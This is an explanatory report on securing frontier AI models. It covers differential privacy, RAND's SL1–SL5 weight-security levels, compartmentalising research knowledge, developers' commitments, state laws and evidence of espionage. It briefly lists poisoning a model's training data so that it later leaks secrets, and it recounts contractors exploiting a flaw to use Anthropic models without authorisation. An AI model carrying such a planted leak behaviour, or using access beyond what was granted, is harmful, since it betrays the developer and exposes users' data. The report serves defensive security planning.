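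**Differential privacy.** This is a limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by a single record, and let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of models it could produce:

**P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ**

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stronger, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. The same limit applies to membership inference:

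**detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ**

If a model is trained with differential privacy at an ε of 0.5 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of records outside the training data can detect at most 1.65 percent of the records in it. This limit holds even for attacks that use the model's weights. But if a record appears eight times in the training data, ε is effectively eight times as large for that record, and the limit rises to about 55 percent. Developers who use differential privacy therefore still need to remove duplicates.

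To limit what a model reveals about any one training example, developers usually cap how much each example can influence an update to the weights, then add random noise to the update. Both steps make the model learn less from the same data, especially from rare examples. Using more examples per update reduces the effect of the noise but takes more computing power.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model trained this way from the start, on the same mixture of data as the company's Gemma 2 models. The model was the largest of its kind to be openly released, but it has only 1 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many, so VaultGemma doesn't show that the method is practical for a leading model.

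Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning takes less compute than using it throughout training. The VaultGemma paper warns that this can create a false sense of security, because it leaves the original training data unprotected, which is a serious gap if that data is sensitive. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its own records has less to worry about, since anyone can already attack the public model.

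A company that has trained a model on users' conversations can't be sure of removing them from the model by deleting the logs. It would have to retrain the model without them, and that would still not affect a stolen copy.

**Protecting embeddings.** Encrypted embeddings have the same weakness as encrypted weights. Search software normally has to decrypt embeddings before comparing them, so an intruder who controls the search server may be able to read them. Elaasar and Lopes recommend controlling who can read stored embeddings, and Morris and colleagues advise companies to protect embeddings as carefully as the original text.

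Morris and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to embeddings could disrupt their attack while leaving searches nearly as accurate. But *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack in which the intruder first trains a program to remove such noise, so noise may not protect a company from an attacker who expects it.

After a theft, the developer can estimate what the thief could learn, because it has the same weights and, unlike the thief, knows what was in the training data. It can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce each of its most sensitive records and use the results to decide whom to warn first. A low probability doesn't prove that a record is safe, since a better prompt might still extract it.

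## How well AI developers protect their models

A company that can keep out a lone hacker may still lose its models to a foreign intelligence service. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five classes of attacker. Each level consists of the measures that would be needed to stop that class, including all those in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
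|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Logins that need more than a password; regular updates; commercial security software |
| SL2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted whenever they move; outside security tests |
| SL3 | A criminal group with $1 million, or an insider | Tools that let staff use the weights without copying them; approval from more than one person; a program to detect disloyal employees |
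| SL4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state, with $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; checks on investors |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the strongest states, with $1 billion | A network with no outside connections; supervision of everyone who enters; equipment and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

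SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. SL3 covers both disgruntled employees and criminal groups. These threats require partly different defenses, but RAND groups them because stopping either takes about the same investment.

The higher levels also require independent layers of security, so that an intruder who breaks through one still faces the others. SL3 has two layers, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. Stopping states takes more layers because they can stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND finding that such a flaw stays out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after an attack developer discovers it.

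RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as levels at which a system can "likely" stop the matching attacker. For SL5, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most of the matching attacker's operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Model copies that serve the public are especially hard to protect because they can't run on a network with no outside connections. RAND recommends developing a new kind of hardware for them, modeled on the hardened devices that use secret keys without revealing them.

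### How RAND set the levels

RAND based the levels mainly on interviews. Of the experts it lists, eight were senior security staff at leading AI companies and six were government security specialists, but only two specialized in insider threats. (The study gives the total as 32 in one place and 31 in another.)

To assign each defense to a security level, RAND started with the experts' scores for each route of attack. It put the defense in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route the defense blocks. For example, only states score above 1 on armed break-ins, so special protection against these attacks belongs at SL4 or SL5.

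This rule could leave a level open to an attack with a 20 percent chance of success, because a score of 1 can mean a chance as high as that. But RAND revised the lists over several rounds with the experts rather than applying the rule mechanically, and took into account how defenses interact and what happens if one fails.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed enormously on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that better tools could ease this disagreement, since a researcher who can run experiments through a restricted program doesn't need to read the weights.

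The levels are therefore informed estimates of what should work. Nobody has tested them by having a state's best hackers attack an SL4 data center. They are more useful for finding gaps in a company's defenses, since a company with excellent network security is still vulnerable if it lets visitors into its server room. RAND stresses that extra spending on one kind of defense doesn't make up for neglecting another.

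### Dividing up what people know

Research ideas are harder to protect than weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate scale for them in July 2026. It has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. A company has to protect its weights first and then add the scale's measures, partly because stolen weights can reveal how their developer made them.

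The scale is based on 44 routes of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they took 38 from the 2024 study, although the two lists don't match exactly. For example, seduction now has its own entry, and password guessing is no longer listed. The six new routes are spying from outside the building, spying from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of people in conversation, former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets.

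Encryption and network controls do little against most of these. The main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing research into separate projects so that few people know all of it. If a spy gets a job at the company, or an employee talks too much, the company loses one project instead of everything.

| Level | How the company divides its knowledge | Examples of other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
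| ISL1 | No formal division | Software that watches important computers for intruders |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Security training; exit procedures for people who leave |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and lists of members | No personal devices for AI research; monitoring of unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system separate the compartments, even for administrators | Strict rules on foreign travel; remote work only from approved places |
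| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments, and each has its own suppliers | No remote work on these ideas; government-style vetting; living quarters on site |

AI tools can undermine these divisions. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show one team another team's secrets. At ISL4, companies can use only assistants that run locally.

Compartments also hinder research. An AI researcher often has to combine ideas about data, architecture and training, and at ISL5 those ideas could be in separate compartments, with no one allowed into all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly challenging and advise companies to organize projects so that fewer people need to work across compartments.

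The panel was better placed to judge the threat than this cost. Most of its 20 experts specialized in security or spying, while only one listed expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The security specialists also disagreed with each other. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states.

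### What developers promise

Anthropic's public commitments are unusually detailed and have changed a lot. Its first safety policy, in 2023, required a set of safeguards for each level of a model's abilities. ASL-3, its security standard for the models it released from May 2025, aimed to protect weights from "non-state threat actors".

Anthropic narrowed this standard on May 14, 2025, days before it took effect, according to the company's published version history (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier version excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. The excluded group could be large if it includes people at the cloud companies that run a developer's machines.

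The same page lists the controls that Anthropic planned in 2024. They included two-person approval, checks on outside software, planting fake model weights to expose intruders, and sweeping offices for listening devices. Anthropic described the list as non-binding.

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped planning to meet ever higher security standards regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) said that ASL-3 had been affordable but that the next levels might be impossible for one company alone, citing RAND's view of SL5 as an example. It also argued that if careful developers paused to improve their security, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

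Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, therefore separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model can do either of two things:

- replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to create a new biological or chemical weapon;
- automate AI research, or speed it up so much that overall progress doubles.

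Anthropic says it can't commit to this recommendation on its own. In a securities filing on November 10, the company said it had reached the threshold for faster AI research, a judgment based mainly on what it expects from future models. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the industry should now have roughly SL4 security.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes to keep its model weights highly protected against "most attackers" but can't guarantee how well its defenses will hold up. It aims to complete by July 1, 2027 a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, which now includes protection for its own data centers. But it also says its models might automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, so the improvements could arrive months after the models that most need protecting.

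In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises only to make a good argument for its decisions and judges that argument itself. This is a fair criticism of the policy as a commitment, but the public goals still have some value because outsiders can see when the company changes or misses one.

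Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 security for models that could give serious help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. For weapons, this is a lower standard than Anthropic recommends, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders or organized criminals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required strong security for models with "High" capabilities and listed types of controls, such as access management and independent audits, but didn't tie them to a RAND level.

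### What outsiders can check

Outsiders know much less about whether these measures work. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and removes details that might help an attacker. This is sensible, but it means readers can't judge the company's security for themselves.

Outside reviewers can see more, but their reviews don't always cover security. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of automated AI research. It didn't audit how well the company protects its model weights.

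Anthropic now requires an outside review when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information that matters to the overall risk. The reviewers can see almost everything and publish their disagreements. They must have experience testing models for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in the company. The policy doesn't require them to know how to test a network's security, although Anthropic may give different sections to different specialists. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether they worked.

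A 2026 incident shows why testing matters. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used the models for unauthorized work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks and for about two of them gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, but they were ordinary outsiders with some inside access, far less capable than the attackers SL4 should stop.

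### Getting ready for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is trying to make the highest security level, SL5, achievable. In May 2025 its co-leader described in *Security* a team of about 40 people that wanted American laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 within three years (Thiergart, 2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that the group now has more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data center operators.

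The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains 43 controls, builds on a US government catalog of security measures, and focuses on what takes years to prepare. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to work under SL5 rules immediately.

This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about when SL5 will be needed, because a company can postpone a ban on remote work until the danger is clear, but it can't build a shielded data center in six months. The plan still depends on unsolved problems. Thiergart's group doesn't know whether processors that meet its requirements will be available in time, or how to keep secure rooms separate when they share power and cooling with the rest of a building.

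In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October 19, it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security rules, mostly to find out how much the rules would slow people down. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic gives no figures for the slowdown, and it left physical security out of most of the work. It also built a prototype of inference verification that runs on its live service.

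### What the law requires

The European Union and California have laws that cover weight security, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three leave most of the technical choices to developers.

| Law | Protecting weights | Reporting theft |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models | A first report within 5 days of learning of a serious breach, including theft of weights |
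| California's SB 53 | A public explanation of how the developer secures unreleased weights | Within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours |

The AI Act requires cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the law's requirements in another way. A company that signs must name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, but the code doesn't require the company to be able to stop a state. The company must also keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, or achieve the same protection by other means.

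SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or copying by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of protection.

California's reporting rule has a large gap. It counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and used it for its own research, the developer might never have to tell the state. The reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

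New York's legislature first passed a bill that could have required developers to report a theft of weights before anyone was hurt, if the theft showed an increased risk of serious harm. The governor then had the bill rewritten to follow California's more closely, while keeping the 72-hour deadline.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule in June. It would treat any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights, or any deliberate, malicious change to them, as a critical safety incident. This would improve on California's rule because the authorities could act before the thief had harmed anyone, but it would still depend on the developer noticing the theft.

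### Evidence that states target AI developers

The clearest court case involves an employee. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips, software and networks in Google's AI supercomputers while preparing to work for companies in China. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into a notes program on a company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

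The espionage verdict means the jury believed Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, or knew the theft would. It doesn't prove that the government ordered the theft. Ding took technical knowledge but no model weights, so the case supports RAND's argument that developers need to protect both.

OpenAI said in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had emailed malware to its employees, and that its defenses had kept the messages out of their work inboxes. This is the company's own account, and even if the group was based in China, that doesn't prove the government was responsible.

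Not all intruders work for a state. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and took details of its technology. The company concluded that the hacker was a private individual. American officials have also accused Chinese companies of copying models through distillation, which doesn't require a break-in. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports misuse linked to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. It shows that people connected with these countries want to use leading models, but not that they have tried to steal the weights.

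States have the means to break into AI companies. RAND cites a statement by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and a report that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. States have also broken into better-protected targets than AI companies, including intelligence agencies.

All this is strong evidence that states could steal a leading model and good evidence that some people want to take AI secrets to benefit a state. No public court case or official statement establishes that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model. The lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring, because such a theft could easily stay secret, and it makes estimates of how often these thefts happen mostly guesswork.

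### How much security is worth its cost

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues for a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo points out that AI is becoming part of the American economy and military, and that AI models will make weaker attackers more dangerous. Building that level of security takes years, so a government that waits for proof of a major theft will be too late to prevent it.

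Many of the experts who dislike the strictest measures accept that the threat is real. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that people who stressed the need for security and people who stressed its high cost generally didn't deny each other's point. The two groups disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost for a particular company.

RAND believes the cost rises steeply with each level. It considers ISL1 and ISL2 cheap enough for almost any company with valuable research. ISL3 is noticeably inconvenient, but defense contractors already work in much the same way. ISL4 and ISL5 would change working life at an AI company, with limits on travel, remote work and contact with colleagues. At ISL5, staff couldn't break the rules even to repair a system that had stopped working. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before starting the next, or to start the slowest projects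 early if they need a high level soon.

Some supporters of open weights think much of this effort is wasted, because keeping a model secret gains only a few months if anyone can download one nearly as good. RAND agrees that guarding copies of an already public model is pointless, and the EU's code makes a similar exception for models less capable than one that anyone can download.

Rivals may also discover secret methods for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of its own innovations. Some new methods give a company an advantage for only a few weeks.

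A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the lead. Suppose tighter security slows a laboratory's research by 10 percent, which costs it 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out its entire lead:

**minimum reduction in the yearly chance of theft = months lost to security ÷ months of lead**

Suppose security slows a laboratory's progress by 1.2 months a year. If the laboratory is six months ahead, the security is worth it only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 1.2 ÷ 6, or 20 percentage points. With a lead of two months, it would have to lower the chance by at least 60 points. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published good estimates of either the slowdown or the chance of theft.

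If thieves used a stolen model to build a weapon or attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. A developer that considers only its lead over competitors will therefore spend too little on security, which is the best argument for legal requirements or government help.

The open-weights argument is also weaker for some assets. It doesn't apply to users' private conversations, and even a public model needs protection from tampering, as the swap at Prime Intellect showed. Secret research methods also keep much of their value. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a laboratory one year behind the leader could, by stealing all of the leader's methods, cut the computing power it needs to train a given model to roughly a third.
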